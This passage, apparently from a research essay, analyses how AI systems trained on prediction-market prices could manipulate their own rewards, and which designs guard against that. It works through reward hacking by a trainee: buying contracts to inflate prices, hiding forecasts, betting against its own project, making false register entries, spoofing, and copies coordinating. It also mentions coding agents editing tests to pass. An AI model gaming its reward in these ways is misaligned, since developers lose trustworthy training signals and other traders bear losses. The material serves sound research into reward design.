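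Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA with a market. Traders would have to set a new price for every step after seeing it. MONA also prevents only tricks that take several steps. If the agent could place a bet or message traders within a single step, it could still raise the price for that step.

### Market making with arguments

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a training method in which one model tries to move the price. The method uses two models and a person, but no money. The first model, the market maker, predicts what probability the person will assign to a claim at the end of the process, and this prediction serves as the price. The second model writes an argument intended to change the prediction as much as possible. The market maker then makes a new prediction, and the two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.

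The market maker is trained to predict the person's final estimate after all the arguments. The arguer is rewarded according to how far each argument moves that prediction. After training, the developer keeps the market maker and discards the arguer.

Hubinger derived this from a market in which a trader can change the event. If the price is $p$ and the trader can change the event's probability to $p'$, each unit of money spent on the right side of the contract earns

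$$\frac{p'}{p} - 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1-p'}{1-p} - 1$$

The first applies when the trader raises the probability, and the second when the trader lowers it. At a price of 60 cents, raising the probability to 90% earns a 50% return, and lowering it to 30% earns 75%. A stable price therefore suggests that no available manipulation would be profitable. If arguments replace manipulations, a stable prediction should reflect what the person would believe after hearing every argument.

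The target is still a belief, so the process could settle on a falsehood that people find more convincing than the truth. Hubinger acknowledges this and hopes that letting the arguer question its earlier versions would expose lies. The arguer must also care only about its next argument, because if it planned ahead, it could collect more reward by releasing its evidence a little at a time. The predictions might also never settle. An arguer earns nothing against a market maker that is always right, so it could do better by unpredictably varying what it reveals.

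A commenter on the post raised a different objection, comparing the method with debate, in which two AIs argue and a person picks the winner. Suppose the person wants the sum of 1,000 numbers, and each argument can add only two numbers. Under Hubinger's method, the person would need about 1,000 arguments to find the total. In a debate, the two sides could keep splitting the sum in half and follow only the half they disagree about, which takes about ten steps.

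In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version in which two copies of the same language model played the market maker and the arguer. The exchange stopped after ten answers from the market maker, or earlier if its last three probabilities were within 20 points of each other. Gho and colleagues prompted existing models instead of training them, and no person gave a final judgment, so the experiment tests whether the exchange improves answers but not whether it works as a reward.

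On five tests of facts, common sense and moral judgment, Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points over their first answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT models gained about 3 points and Llama models about 5. Both gained 1 or 2 points on most of the other tests and lost about 1 on questions of justice. The large open model gpt-oss-120b did worse on four of the five tests.

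Some of these gains may come from having more chances to reconsider, since the gains are measured against the first answer. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than in a debate. They assumed that both copies would take part in good faith and did not test deceptive arguments, even though the arguer's task gives it a reason to deceive.

### Archived prices and live markets

A trainee can change its target only if it can act before the developer reads it.

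| Work | Target | When the developer reads it | Could the trainee affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and co-authors | A range between the price and the outcome | After settlement | No |
| Levy | The current price | Before training | No |
| Turtel and colleagues; Afifi and colleagues | The outcome | After settlement, before training | No |
| Guo and colleagues | The later return on a share | From past records | No |
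| Lee and colleagues (proposal) | A later price, or a mix of price and outcome | After the forecast date | Only if it can act on a live market before the reading |
| Farquhar and colleagues (suggestion) | A market's opinion of a step | Just after the step | Yes, within that step |
| Hubinger (proposal) | A person's final belief | After the last argument | Yes, moving the prediction is the arguer's task |

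None of the trained systems in the table could trade in the market that rewarded it. They could only produce forecasts and, in some cases, search for information. Their results provide useful evidence about noise and bias, but almost none about what happens when a system can manipulate the reward it is trained on.

Archived records can still contain other people's manipulation. A forecaster trained on Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts from spring 2026 would score better if it learned to anticipate the late price pushes. One trained on the Paris temperature contracts would have to predict the faulty readings as well as the weather.

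Developers have reason to move towards live markets because the supply of suitable training questions is limited. A model may already know how older questions turned out, so developers mostly want questions that settled after its training data ends. One way around this shortage is to use later prices for questions that have not settled. Lee and colleagues also suggest training on public economic statistics, or on invented news reports that reverse an event's outcome, neither of which requires a live market.

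A planner has fewer alternatives to live prices than a forecaster does, because no archive contains a price for a plan it has just written. Even a forecaster can affect its target once people act on its forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this feedback among the problems that still need methods. Levy's experiment would use live prices if the developer published each forecast and read the price a day later. Forecasting startups already let their AI systems trade, and if one used the resulting profits as a training reward, its AI could influence its own reward.

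## What a trainee gains by moving its own reward

An AI rewarded with a live market price can increase its reward by pushing the price up, but it has to overpay for contracts to do so. In Hanson's automated market maker, a formula sets every price, so both the added reward and the overpayment can be calculated exactly.

### The best price for the trainee

Suppose the desalination plant has a true chance $\pi$ of opening on time, and the contract already trades at that price. By the payoff rule in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), a trader who moves the price to $p$ ends up with $b\ln\frac{p}{\pi}$ if the plant opens on time and $b\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\pi}$ if it does not. Weighting these two results by their true probabilities gives an expected loss of

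$$b\left[\pi\ln\frac{\pi}{p}+(1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-p}\right]=b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $\pi$ and $p$, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

Now let the trainee's reward be $w \times p$. Here $w$ is the trading loss, in dollars, that the training treats as equal in value to raising the price from zero to $1. The trainee should keep buying until a further rise in the price costs as much as it earns, which happens when

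$$w=\frac{b\,(p-\pi)}{p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p-\pi=\frac{w\,p(1-p)}{b}$$

If $\pi$ is 50%, $b$ is 100 and $w$ is 10, the best price is about 52.5 cents. The trainee buys ten contracts for a little over $5, gains 25 cents of reward and loses about 12.5 cents on the trade on average.

| Push above 50 cents | Gain in reward | Expected trading loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $0.10 | $0.02 | $0.08 |
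| 2.5 points | $0.25 | $0.125 | $0.125 |
| 5 points | $0.50 | $0.50 | about zero |
| 10 points | $1.00 | $2.04 | −$1.04 |

The trainee can always profit in this market by making a small enough push. A push of size $d$ gains $wd$ and costs roughly $bd^2/2\pi(1-\pi)$. The gain grows in proportion to the push and the cost grows with its square, so a small enough push gains more than it costs. A deeper market makes the most profitable push smaller, but never zero. With $b$ at 10,000, that push is about a fortieth of a point and nets the trainee about an eighth of a cent.

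The result depends on there being no trading fees, because fees, like the reward, grow in proportion to the push. Each point of the push in the example takes about $2 worth of contracts and earns 10 cents of reward, so a 5% fee on purchases would cancel the gain.

The trainee may also make money while it inflates the price. If the contract trades at 40 cents and the trainee knows that the right price is 50 cents, it expects to earn $2.04 by correcting the price. If it pushes the price further, to 52.5 cents, it still expects to earn $1.92. A developer who checked for manipulation by looking for trading losses would miss this case.

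### When traders undo part of the push

Suppose other traders undo a quarter of the push before the developer reads the price, which is roughly what happened within a week on Manifold. Each point the trainee buys then adds three-quarters of a point to the price the developer reads, while its contracts cost as much as before. The best push falls to 1.9 points, and 1.4 of them remain when the developer reads the price. The trainee gains 14 cents in reward and expects to lose 7 on its contracts, so its net gain falls from 12.5 cents to 7.

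If a share $r$ of the push remains, the net gain and the error in the reward are both multiplied by about $r^2$. Traders who undo 90% of a push therefore reduce the error by about 99%, because the trainee also has less reason to push. This favours active markets, but it assumes that traders undo the same share whatever they think of the buyer.

### Traders with something to gain outside the market

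*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) studies what happens when the other traders do think about this. In its model, Alice has private news, trades first, and receives a payment from outside the market that rises with the final price. Bob trades last and moves the price to whatever he believes, so Alice can raise the final price only by convincing him that her news is good. The KL formula above gives her cost of misrepresenting her news.

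In one of their examples, scaled up to $b = 100$, Alice receives $1 for every cent of the final price. Good news justifies a price of 64 cents and bad news 54 cents. If the news is bad, pushing the price from 54 to 64 cents would cost her $2.10. If Bob believed her, the final price would be 10 cents higher and she would collect another $10. Bob therefore has no reason to trust a price of 64 cents.

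Alice can still convince him by overpaying. With good news, she raises the price to 74.7 cents, which costs her $2.80 in expected trading profit. With bad news, the same move would cost her $10, as much as the lie could earn. Bob can therefore trust the higher price, and the final price reflects what each of them knows. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers get a degree to prove their ability because studying is easier for them than for others.

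However, only the final price is accurate. Alice has good news 90% of the time in this example and overstates it every time, so a developer who read the price before Bob traded would be using a figure almost 10 cents too high on average.

Full revelation also requires that bad news doesn't give Alice a much stronger reason to persuade Bob her news is good than good news does. Chen and colleagues prove that this condition holds whenever the two traders' clues are unrelated, as with a trainee who knows about the pumps and an official who knows about the permit. It can fail when the clues are related. In their counterexample, the clues almost always disagree, and the event is certain if both are favourable. When Alice has bad news, Bob probably has good news, so a successful lie could raise the price from 2 cents to a dollar. In one version, she would be willing to raise the price as high as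 66 cents to disguise bad news but no higher than 12 cents to prove good news, so Bob cannot tell which she has.

Even when full revelation is possible, Alice may not choose it. The first example has another equilibrium, in which she moves the price to 64 cents whatever her news is, and Bob learns nothing from her. Chen and colleagues give several reasons to expect the revealing equilibrium, including that no other equilibrium gives the two traders a higher combined payoff when the outside payment is proportional to the price. But Alice expects to lose $2.52 on her trades in the revealing equilibrium and only 21 cents in the other. Her outside payment averages the same in both, because the final price averages 63 cents either way. She is in the same position as the contractor in Hanson and Oprea's model, who has to keep buying just to stop the price from falling.

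These results assume that Bob knows about Alice's outside payment. If he knows only that she might have one, and the payment is large enough, no equilibrium reveals all her information. An Alice with bad news and an outside payment can imitate an Alice with good news and no payment.

This seems to conflict with Hanson and Oprea's result that uncertainty about a manipulator can improve accuracy. In their model, though, other traders are unsure which price the manipulator wants, and they can respond by doing more research. Alice always wants a higher price, and she has news that Bob cannot get elsewhere. A planner in training is more like Alice. If it trades through an ordinary account, it is also anonymous, and Chen and colleagues point out that anonymous manipulators may be unable to gain credibility by overpaying.

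### Concealing a forecast to protect a trade

A trainee with two sources of reward may have a reason to make its forecasts vague. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami analysed this conflict in 2010, and *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives* (2010) illustrates their model with a small example. Alice publishes a forecast about one event. Bob then trades in a second market, and Alice trades there after him. Each has half of the information that determines what the contract in that market pays.

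If Alice's forecast reveals nothing, Bob can use only his own half, and Alice earns $b\ln 2$ from hers, or $69 when $b$ is 100. If she forecasts honestly, Bob works out her half and moves the price to the right value, so she earns nothing. A forecast of 50% keeps her $69 profit but lowers her forecasting score. When the developer gives the forecasting score and the trading profit equal weight, the loss in score exactly cancels the gain in profit. If trading profit has more weight, she does better by hiding what she knows.

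Dimitrov and Sami define the limiting ratio as the greatest relative weight at which a forecaster still does best by being honest. The ratio is 1 in this example, and in general it depends on how much the first forecast reveals about the second market. A forecaster could face this conflict if it earned an accuracy reward for its published forecasts about the plant as well as profits from electricity contracts.

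### Which rewards each channel affects

The possible gains depend on which signal the developer uses. This table covers one question at a time, for a planner that benefits from a "yes" result.

| Reward signal | Betting | Spreading or withholding information | Changing the settlement or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price when the developer asks the question | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Later price | Raises the reward until traders correct the price | Raises the reward and may cost nothing | Raises the reward once traders expect the change |
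| Final outcome | Matters only if the price influences the event | Matters only if people act on the information | Raises the reward directly |
| Trading profit | Pays if others follow and the trainee then sells | Pays if the trainee trades beforehand | Pays if the trainee holds the winning side |

The price at the time of a question is safe from the trainee's influence only within that question. If the trainee pushes the price up today and the effect lasts until tomorrow, tomorrow's starting price will also be higher. Training would encourage this only if the developer added up rewards across questions.

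Trading profit is the only signal that automatically penalizes the trainee for a losing bet. But the trainee can profit from falling prices as well as rising ones, so a planner could make money by betting against its own plant and delaying it.

### Pulling the price towards a forecast

The incentives differ for a forecaster whose reward depends on how close its forecast $q$ comes to a later price $m$. Suppose it loses $w(q-m)^2$. Hanson and Oprea gave their manipulator the same quadratic penalty, with a target price in place of $q$.

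Suppose the trainee has answered 70% when the true chance is 60% and the price is 60 cents. With $w$ and $b$ both at 100, its penalty is $1. It does best by buying until the price reaches about 63 cents, which reduces the penalty to 47 cents but loses an expected 21 cents on the trades. A forecaster that believed its own 70% would buy more, because it would expect to profit.

These pushes go up or down depending on the forecast, so traders can't correct for them by subtracting an average push, and the price record may show no overall bias. They still harm training, because bad forecasts receive smaller penalties than they should and training does less to correct them.

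A forecaster can also influence its target without trading, if later forecasters learn from what it publishes. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) analyses markets that pay most participants according to a later participant's report rather than the outcome. It calculates how much private information the later participant needs so that earlier ones can gain almost nothing by misreporting. On a question that few people have researched, the later price may depend too heavily on the trainee's own forecast to test it.

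### Losses that do not count

The subsidy argument relies on manipulators losing money, but a loss discourages a trainee only if the developer subtracts it from the reward. Subtracting only a tenth of the loss has the same effect as multiplying $w$ by ten. In the first example, this would raise the trainee's best price from 52.5 to 70.7 cents.

If the developer subtracts nothing, the trainee gains from every further purchase, and only its budget limits how far it can push the price. The $1,000 in the desalination planner's account could raise the price from 50 cents to 99.998 cents. Informed traders would still collect the subsidy by selling to the trainee. They might eventually correct the price, but the prospect of their profits would not discourage the trainee.

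A market's rules can also remove the loss. Teschner et al. describe a company that uses two markets to choose between two job candidates, A and B, and cancels all bets on the one it rejects. B's price is correct and above 70 cents. A's price is below 70 cents, but an expert knows it should be 70. The expert can profit by raising A's price to 70 cents and pushing B's below that. The company then hires A and cancels the expert's losing bets on B, while the expert keeps the profit on A. A planner could use the same trick against a rival construction plan.

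### Many copies of one model

If a developer runs many copies of a trainee at once, how it rewards them determines whether they push a shared price further than a single copy would. Suppose ten copies each receive $10 \times p$ from the same contract, and each cares only about its own reward and losses. After the first has raised the price to 52.5 cents, a second copy would pay as much for another small rise as it would gain, so it has no reason to push the price higher. But if the developer rewards the copies for their combined total, the effect is the same as raising $w$ to 100, and the best price is again 70.7 cents.

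The subsidy argument assumes that traders are not systematically wrong about the manipulator, which is another problem when copies of a planner trade in different markets. A thousand copies would all push their prices up. Traders who knew the typical push could subtract it, as they do in Hanson and Oprea's model. But each training update could change the size of the push. Traders would then err in the same direction in all thousand markets, so the developer could not remove the errors by averaging.

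Some copies may also control the event being bet on. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das extend their earlier model, in which traders vote on the outcome, to a wide class of market scoring rules. Prices remain informative if some of the people who decide the outcome are unlikely to trade. If all of them are likely to trade, they coordinate their bets and votes, as in the earlier model. Under the logarithmic rule, the first trader moves the price to 80 cents and stops. With $b$ at 100, the first trader earns $47 and the second earns $22, regardless of their private clues. A planner and a trading agent built on the same AI model could reach this arrangement without communicating.

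### Rivals built on the same model

Informed traders can correct a price only if they know something that the manipulator's trades and statements didn't reveal. By late 2026, many of these traders may use AI forecasters, and some may use the same model as the trainee. Suppose ten traders have estimates that are typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by 3.2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 9.1 points, which is only slightly better than one trader's estimate.

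AI traders may also compete less than the subsidy argument requires. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated markets in which informed traders used reinforcement learning. The traders learned to earn more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude, and prices became less efficient. One of the two mechanisms behind these profits was a price-trigger strategy, in which traders limit their orders until a price movement suggests that another trader has stopped doing so.

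In the earlier example based on Kyle's market, the contractor's losses attracted a second researcher, whose trading reduced the typical price error from 14.1 to 11.5 cents. If the two researchers learned to trade as a single trader, each would earn $7.07 instead of $6.67, and the error would return to 14.1 cents. The contractor would still be paying the subsidy, but prices would be no more accurate than with one researcher.

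Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that traders cannot collude without an agreement or intent. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", but less accurate prices would make a worse reward whatever the behaviour is called.

The other premises of the subsidy argument are also weak for a planner. A planner may know when the developer will read the price, so it can trade just before then, leaving no one time to respond. Its job is to change the event the contract pays on, and its plan is traders' main evidence about that event.

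### When training would reinforce a push

A profitable push affects training only if the trainee sometimes makes one, makes it before the developer reads the reward, and receives a higher reward as a result. Suppose it places a bet in a share $s$ of its attempts, and those attempts earn $\Delta$ more on average than the others. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of betting, the average training update to that parameter is proportional to

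$$s(1-s)\,\Delta$$

With archived prices, $\Delta$ is zero because no action can change them. With live prices, $\Delta$ can be positive, but the update is still zero if the trainee never bets. The desalination planner would probably place a few such bets by accident, because it already trades to hedge electricity costs. A model trained on text about market manipulation might also place them deliberately.

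Noise in the prices makes a small gain hard to learn. Suppose the prices of different plans typically vary by 10 points for other reasons. A statistician would need about 128 attempts with a bet and 128 without to distinguish a push of 2.5 points from chance at two standard errors. At one plan an hour, that would take almost 11 days. If the developer subtracts only a tenth of the losses, the push that is worthwhile grows to 20.7 points, which the statistician could detect with about two attempts of each kind. A training algorithm does not run this test, but it learns from the same noisy rewards.

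The trainee's gain also depends on how the developer assigns rewards. If 16 attempts all receive the same price reading and the algorithm compares them with one another, as in Levy's experiment, a push raises all 16 rewards equally and the trainee learns nothing from it. If the developer reads the price separately after each plan, a lasting push also raises the next plan's reward, which reduces $\Delta$. Rewarding the change in price since the previous reading would stop a push from raising the next plan's reward, but the trainee would then receive full credit for its push.

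Models already exploit flaws in other kinds of grading. For example, coding agents have passed tests by editing them or by writing code that handles only the tested cases.

### Learning agents that manipulate benchmarks

The closest experiments to a trainee with a price reward come from research on financial benchmarks, which are published figures, calculated from trades or reports, that determine what other contracts pay. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) describes the conflict of interest behind several recent scandals, in which benchmarks depend on the trades or reports of firms whose profits depend on the benchmark. These firms may also split one large trade into many small ones, which makes it harder for the benchmark's administrator to judge how much weight the trades deserve.

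*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market in which a manipulator has a stake in a benchmark. The manipulator followed a simple fixed strategy in some simulations and one it had learned through deep reinforcement learning in others. It earned less from trading, but its gains from the benchmark more than made up the difference. Anyone with the opposite stake in the benchmark would lose. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) had reported the same pattern of gains and losses without a learning agent.

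This is the trade-off from the start of the section, with the benchmark payment in place of $w \times p$. The simulations show that a learning algorithm can discover it, but they are a poor test of whether other traders would prevent it, because the background traders used "zero-intelligence" strategies. These traders chose prices partly at random and did not try to work out why the market had moved.

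A learning agent may be able to move a price without buying anything. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others see demand that doesn't exist. Cartea (2023), in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, derived conditions under which a learning algorithm will start to spoof, and found that conditions on the Nasdaq stock exchange favoured it. This is a prediction from a simple model fitted to market data, not an observation of an algorithm spoofing. But if a developer used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell as the reward, a trainee could raise its reward with a single unfilled order. The KL formula would then overstate the cost of moving the price, since an unfilled order costs nothing.

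## Designs that protect the reward

A developer can calculate the reward from completed trades only, so that the trainee cannot raise it with an unfilled order. Most safeguards, like this one, block only one way to raise the reward, so a developer needs several.

### Prices recorded before the trainee could act

A forecaster can't influence a price that the developer recorded before asking the question, but earlier versions of it may have. Suppose version 7 of a forecaster publishes a 70% forecast for the desalination plant. Traders who would otherwise have said 60% give that forecast and their own estimate equal weight, so the price moves to 65 cents, and the developer records that price as the target for version 8. If version 8 repeats the 70% forecast, its squared error is 0.0025 instead of 0.01, so an error that both versions share gets a quarter of the penalty it should.

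The developer could drop every question on which an earlier version or another copy had traded or published a forecast. That requires a complete record of every copy's trades and forecasts, which the developer won't have once customers are using the model. Prices from before the first version's release avoid this problem, but the model being trained may already know how those older questions turned out.

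Safe training targets also don't guarantee safe behaviour later. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways a forecaster could come to influence the events it predicts, even if nobody trains it to. One is that a model trained only on historical data may keep seeking high scores in a setting where its forecasts affect events. Another is selection. If a developer tries ten versions in live markets and keeps the most accurate, a version whose forecasts pull prices towards them has an advantage.

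### Barring the trainee from trading

A trading ban stops the planner from influencing its reward through bets. It also prevents the planner from hedging the plant's electricity costs and keeps traders from learning anything from its bets.

The planner could still raise the price through other people. It could tell a pump supplier that the city will place a larger order if the contract stays above 70 cents, which gives the supplier a reason to buy the contract. The developer can extend the ban to its other AI agents and to firms that the planner pays, but it has little control over a supplier that trades on its own initiative. A ban also doesn't prevent misleading plans or false register entries.

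If the planner has to keep trading, the developer can subtract all of the planner's trading losses from its reward and choose a market where the fees on each purchase exceed the resulting gain in reward. An intermediary's losses would still not reduce the planner's reward.

### Averaging over time

Averaging the price over a period makes it less useful to trade just before a known reading, as it did when Polymarket began to settle its Bitcoin contracts on a 60-second average. But the traders who had been pushing the price there did so only seconds before settlement.

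In a thin market, one purchase can affect the whole average. Suppose the trainee raises the desalination price by 5 points at the start of a week, and traders steadily undo a quarter of the push by the end. The weekly average is still about 4.4 points too high, although the trainee has paid for only one push and the developer has waited a week for the reward. Reading the price at a secret random time would prevent last-minute pushes as well as averaging does, but it wouldn't prevent a lasting push either.

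### Combining several exchanges

A developer can also combine prices from several exchanges that list the same contract. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) analyses which kind of average costs the most to manipulate. It is the mean if each further increase in a price costs more than the last, as in Hanson's automated market maker. In that case, the cheapest way to raise the mean is to push every price up a little.

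The median is better when a manipulator's main cost is a fixed amount for each price, such as the cost of opening a verified account. The manipulator could then raise the mean by pushing a single price a long way, but would have to move about half of the prices to raise the median. When both kinds of cost matter, the best choice can be a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest prices.

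Suppose five exchanges each run an automated market in the desalination contract, with the price at 50 cents and $b$ at 100. The trainee wants to raise the combined price by 5 points. Its cheapest method costs the following, counting expected trading losses and account fees:

| Combined price | No account fee | $5 per exchange | $10 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | $2.51 | $16.45 | $24.38 |
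| Mean of the middle three | $2.01 | $18.41 | $29.43 |
| Median | $1.51 | $16.51 | $31.51 |

Hernando-Veciana uses this reasoning to explain why benchmarks in traditional finance are usually means. Medians are more common in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain carry out contracts. A bad benchmark can lead to large losses there. In one attack, a trader used $10 million to inflate the price of a token on the platform Mango Markets, borrowed more than $116 million against it and then defaulted.

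Some exchanges may be harder to manipulate than others. When costs rise steeply with the size of the push, Hernando-Veciana recommends weighting each price by the cost of moving it a little further. Suppose $b$ is 100 on one exchange and 900 on another. An equally weighted average is as hard to move as a single market with $b$ at 360, so it is less secure than the larger exchange's price alone. With weights of 10% and 90%, the average is as hard to move as a single market with $b$ at 1,000.

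Volume can be a poor guide to these weights. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, modelled traders who hold contracts that pay according to a benchmark and can also trade the underlying asset. A trader's incentive to manipulate depends on their "capacity share", the fraction of the market's response to a price change that comes from them. A trader with a 10% share buys about a tenth of a unit extra of the asset for every contract they hold. Zhang estimated that the largest trader's share ranges from about a tenth to a third across futures markets. To limit manipulation, the benchmark should give more weight to liquid and competitive markets, even if others have more volume.

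A reward of $10 times the price gives the trainee the same incentive as holding ten contracts that each pay $1. But Zhang assumes that each extra unit of the asset is worth less to the buyer, as with oil that someone has to store. Extra $1 contracts don't lose value this way unless the trader dislikes risk, so competition may restrain an AI less than it restrains an oil trader.

Zhang also redesigned the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, to make it harder to manipulate. The new formula reduces the variance from manipulation by a factor of 140, but keeps only 68.8% of the index's sensitivity to real changes in volatility. A price reward could involve the same trade-off, because a formula that responds less to manipulation may also respond less to a better plan.

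### Deciding how much each trade counts

Within one market, the developer can calculate the reward as a weighted average of recent trade prices. Duffie and Dworczak found that such an average can deter all manipulation only if

$$R \le n\,\gamma\,\bar{s}$$

Here $R$ is the most that any trader gains when the benchmark rises by $1, $n$ is the number of trades, $\bar{s}$ is their average size, and $\gamma$ is the cost of trading one contract at a price that is wrong by $1. If the trader loses exactly the mispricing, $\gamma$ is 1 and the right side is the expected number of contracts traded. With a reward of $10 times the price, the developer therefore can't rule out manipulation in an hour when it expects fewer than ten contracts to be traded.

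The average price should give small trades almost no weight, because they are cheap to make at a false price. But ignoring them would discard the information in honest small trades, so the most accurate average usually allows some manipulation. Duffie and Dworczak compare three sets of weights in a numerical example.

| Weight of each trade | Traders who manipulate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
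| Most accurate weights if traders can't split orders | 28% | 0.142 |
| Proportional to size, up to a cap | 24% | 0.149 |
| Proportional to size, with no cap | 7% | 0.190 |

The last row is the volume-weighted average that many exchanges use. It is the best option if traders can secretly split a large order into small ones, because splitting gains them nothing under this average.

These error figures assume that manipulators are equally likely to push the price up or down. A planner would always push it up, so its pushes would add up to a bias, and volume weighting may be a better choice than the table suggests. The model behind the table also assumes that traders don't collude. In the published version of the paper, however, Duffie and Dworczak identify the only linear benchmark that resists a certain form of collusion.

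### Paying for liquidity

Averages are of little use if hardly anyone trades. *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers* (Tetlock and Hahn, 2007) studies a decision maker who pays to increase trading. In its example, a farmer sets up a market on local rainfall before deciding how much effort to put into planting. Weather experts would like to trade, but an ordinary dealer would expect to lose money to them and stay away. The farmer is willing to act as the dealer and accept the expected loss because the price leads to a better planting decision.

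Tetlock and Hahn then add a stakeholder who trades to influence the planting decision. In a more liquid market, each order moves the price less, so the informed trader bets more and the stakeholder needs a larger, more expensive trade to achieve the same effect. Tetlock and Hahn's equations imply that if the farmer halves the effect of each order on the price, the stakeholder's influence on the price falls by about a third. The price then removes 68% of the uncertainty about rainfall instead of 50%.

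The farmer gains from this subsidy only if the market would otherwise be illiquid, so the subsidy suits a contract on one plant. But Tetlock and Hahn make two assumptions that don't fit the desalination planner: that the decision maker can't affect the outcome, and that the stakeholder is as likely to want a low price as a high one.

With Hanson's automated market maker, the developer increases liquidity by raising $b$, and can lose at most $b\ln 2$ on a contract that starts at 50 cents. Suppose the trainee's reward is again $10 times the price and it bears its own trading losses. To limit the trainee's most profitable push to half a cent, the developer has to set $b$ to 500 and risk losing up to $347 per contract. If trading losses don't reduce the trainee's reward, it will spend its whole $1,000 pushing up the price. It could then raise the price to 54.8 cents even if $b$ were 10,000, which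 would put up to $6,931 of the developer's money at risk.

Higher liquidity also makes it more expensive for honest traders to correct the price. Suppose the price is 60 cents and an engineer with $100 knows that it should be 40. With $b$ at 100, the engineer can correct it for $41. With $b$ at 10,000, spending the whole $100 lowers it only to 59.4 cents. The larger potential profit may attract richer traders, but the price will stay near 60 cents until they arrive.

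### Dropping thin markets

The developer could instead ignore any market that is cheap to move. This requires no subsidy, but it removes most of the questions a planner needs, such as those about building projects, and the trainee would learn mostly about elections and Bitcoin.

The trainee might also learn to make thin markets pass the developer's filter. For example, if the developer selects markets by volume, a trainee with two accounts can create volume by trading with itself. The developer could more safely select markets by the cost of moving the price 5 points, measured at times the trainee can't predict.

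That cost changes during the day, so the developer also needs to check it at each reading. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 56% of the windows with unusually large late pushes fell overnight, compared with 40% of the others. A market that passes this check may still correct slowly, as the Manifold markets with the most traders did.

### Checking a random sample against outcomes

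The developer can reward every attempt with the price and later compare a random sample of those prices with what happened. A small sample is enough to find large errors. If prices are near 50 cents, the developer needs 25 settled questions to distinguish an average error of 20 points from chance at two standard errors, and 1,600 to distinguish an error of 2.5 points.

The developer can also use the sample to correct the rewards. Suppose it checks each attempt with probability $a$, and $A$ is 1 for the attempts it checks and 0 for the rest. If $m$ is the price and $o$ the outcome, it can set the reward to

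$$m + \frac{A}{a}(o - m)$$

On average, the corrected reward equals the true chance of the event, whatever the price. The trainee therefore gains nothing on average by moving the price, unless the price affects the event. But if the developer checks 10% of attempts and the price correctly reflects a 60% chance at 60 cents, the reward has a standard deviation of 1.55, compared with 0.49 for the outcome alone. The correction brings back the noise and delay that prices were meant to avoid.

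The sample also has to cover every kind of question. If the developer checks only questions that settle within a month, the trainee can learn to push the prices of contracts that settle later. A price that correctly predicted a false entry in the water register will also pass a check against the official outcome.

### Forecasters who can affect the event

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make events more predictable, even when that harms the person who asked for the forecast. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for scoring rules that don't create this incentive.

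A simple example is to subtract the forecaster's Brier score from a bonus of 1 that it receives if the plant opens on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster with no influence over the event still does best by being honest. If the chance of an on-time opening is $p$, an honest forecaster expects

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This expected score always rises with $p$, so the forecaster never gains by making failure more likely. In the earlier example, lenders followed a published forecast, and the forecaster got a better Brier score by predicting failure. With the bonus, its expected score is 0.81 if the lenders fund the project and 0.0025 if they withdraw.

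Shi and colleagues characterised all the proper scoring rules with this property and found that they can be expensive. With $n$ forecasters, the worst-case payment is of the order of $n$ times what it would be without the protection. Intuitively, each forecaster needs a bonus because any one of them could sabotage the project. The expense matters less in training, where the bonus is a numerical reward rather than money.

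But the bonus gives the forecaster a stake in the plant opening, so the forecaster gains from a false register entry. The bonus also doesn't guarantee honesty when the forecast affects the event. In the earlier example where a forecast of $q$ makes the chance of success $0.2 + 0.6q$, the forecaster would do best by reporting 100%, which makes the true chance 80%.

### Forecasters who compete

A bonus requires the developer to decide which outcomes are good. Hudson proposed a method that avoids this requirement. It is meant for a decision maker who asks what would happen under each of several options, chooses one, and scores only the forecasts for that option. Because each forecast assumes a particular option, it can't change the outcome it predicts by influencing which option is chosen. But this arrangement gives a single forecaster a reason to steer the decision maker towards the option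 whose outcome is easiest to predict.

Suppose the plant has a 50% chance of opening on time under plan A and 25% under plan B, and the city picks the plan with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), because the city builds plan A. The forecaster can improve that score by claiming that plan A has only a 20% chance. The city then builds plan B, for which the forecaster's honest 25% forecast has an expected score of 0.1875. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this manipulation if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the city always picks the plan that looks best.

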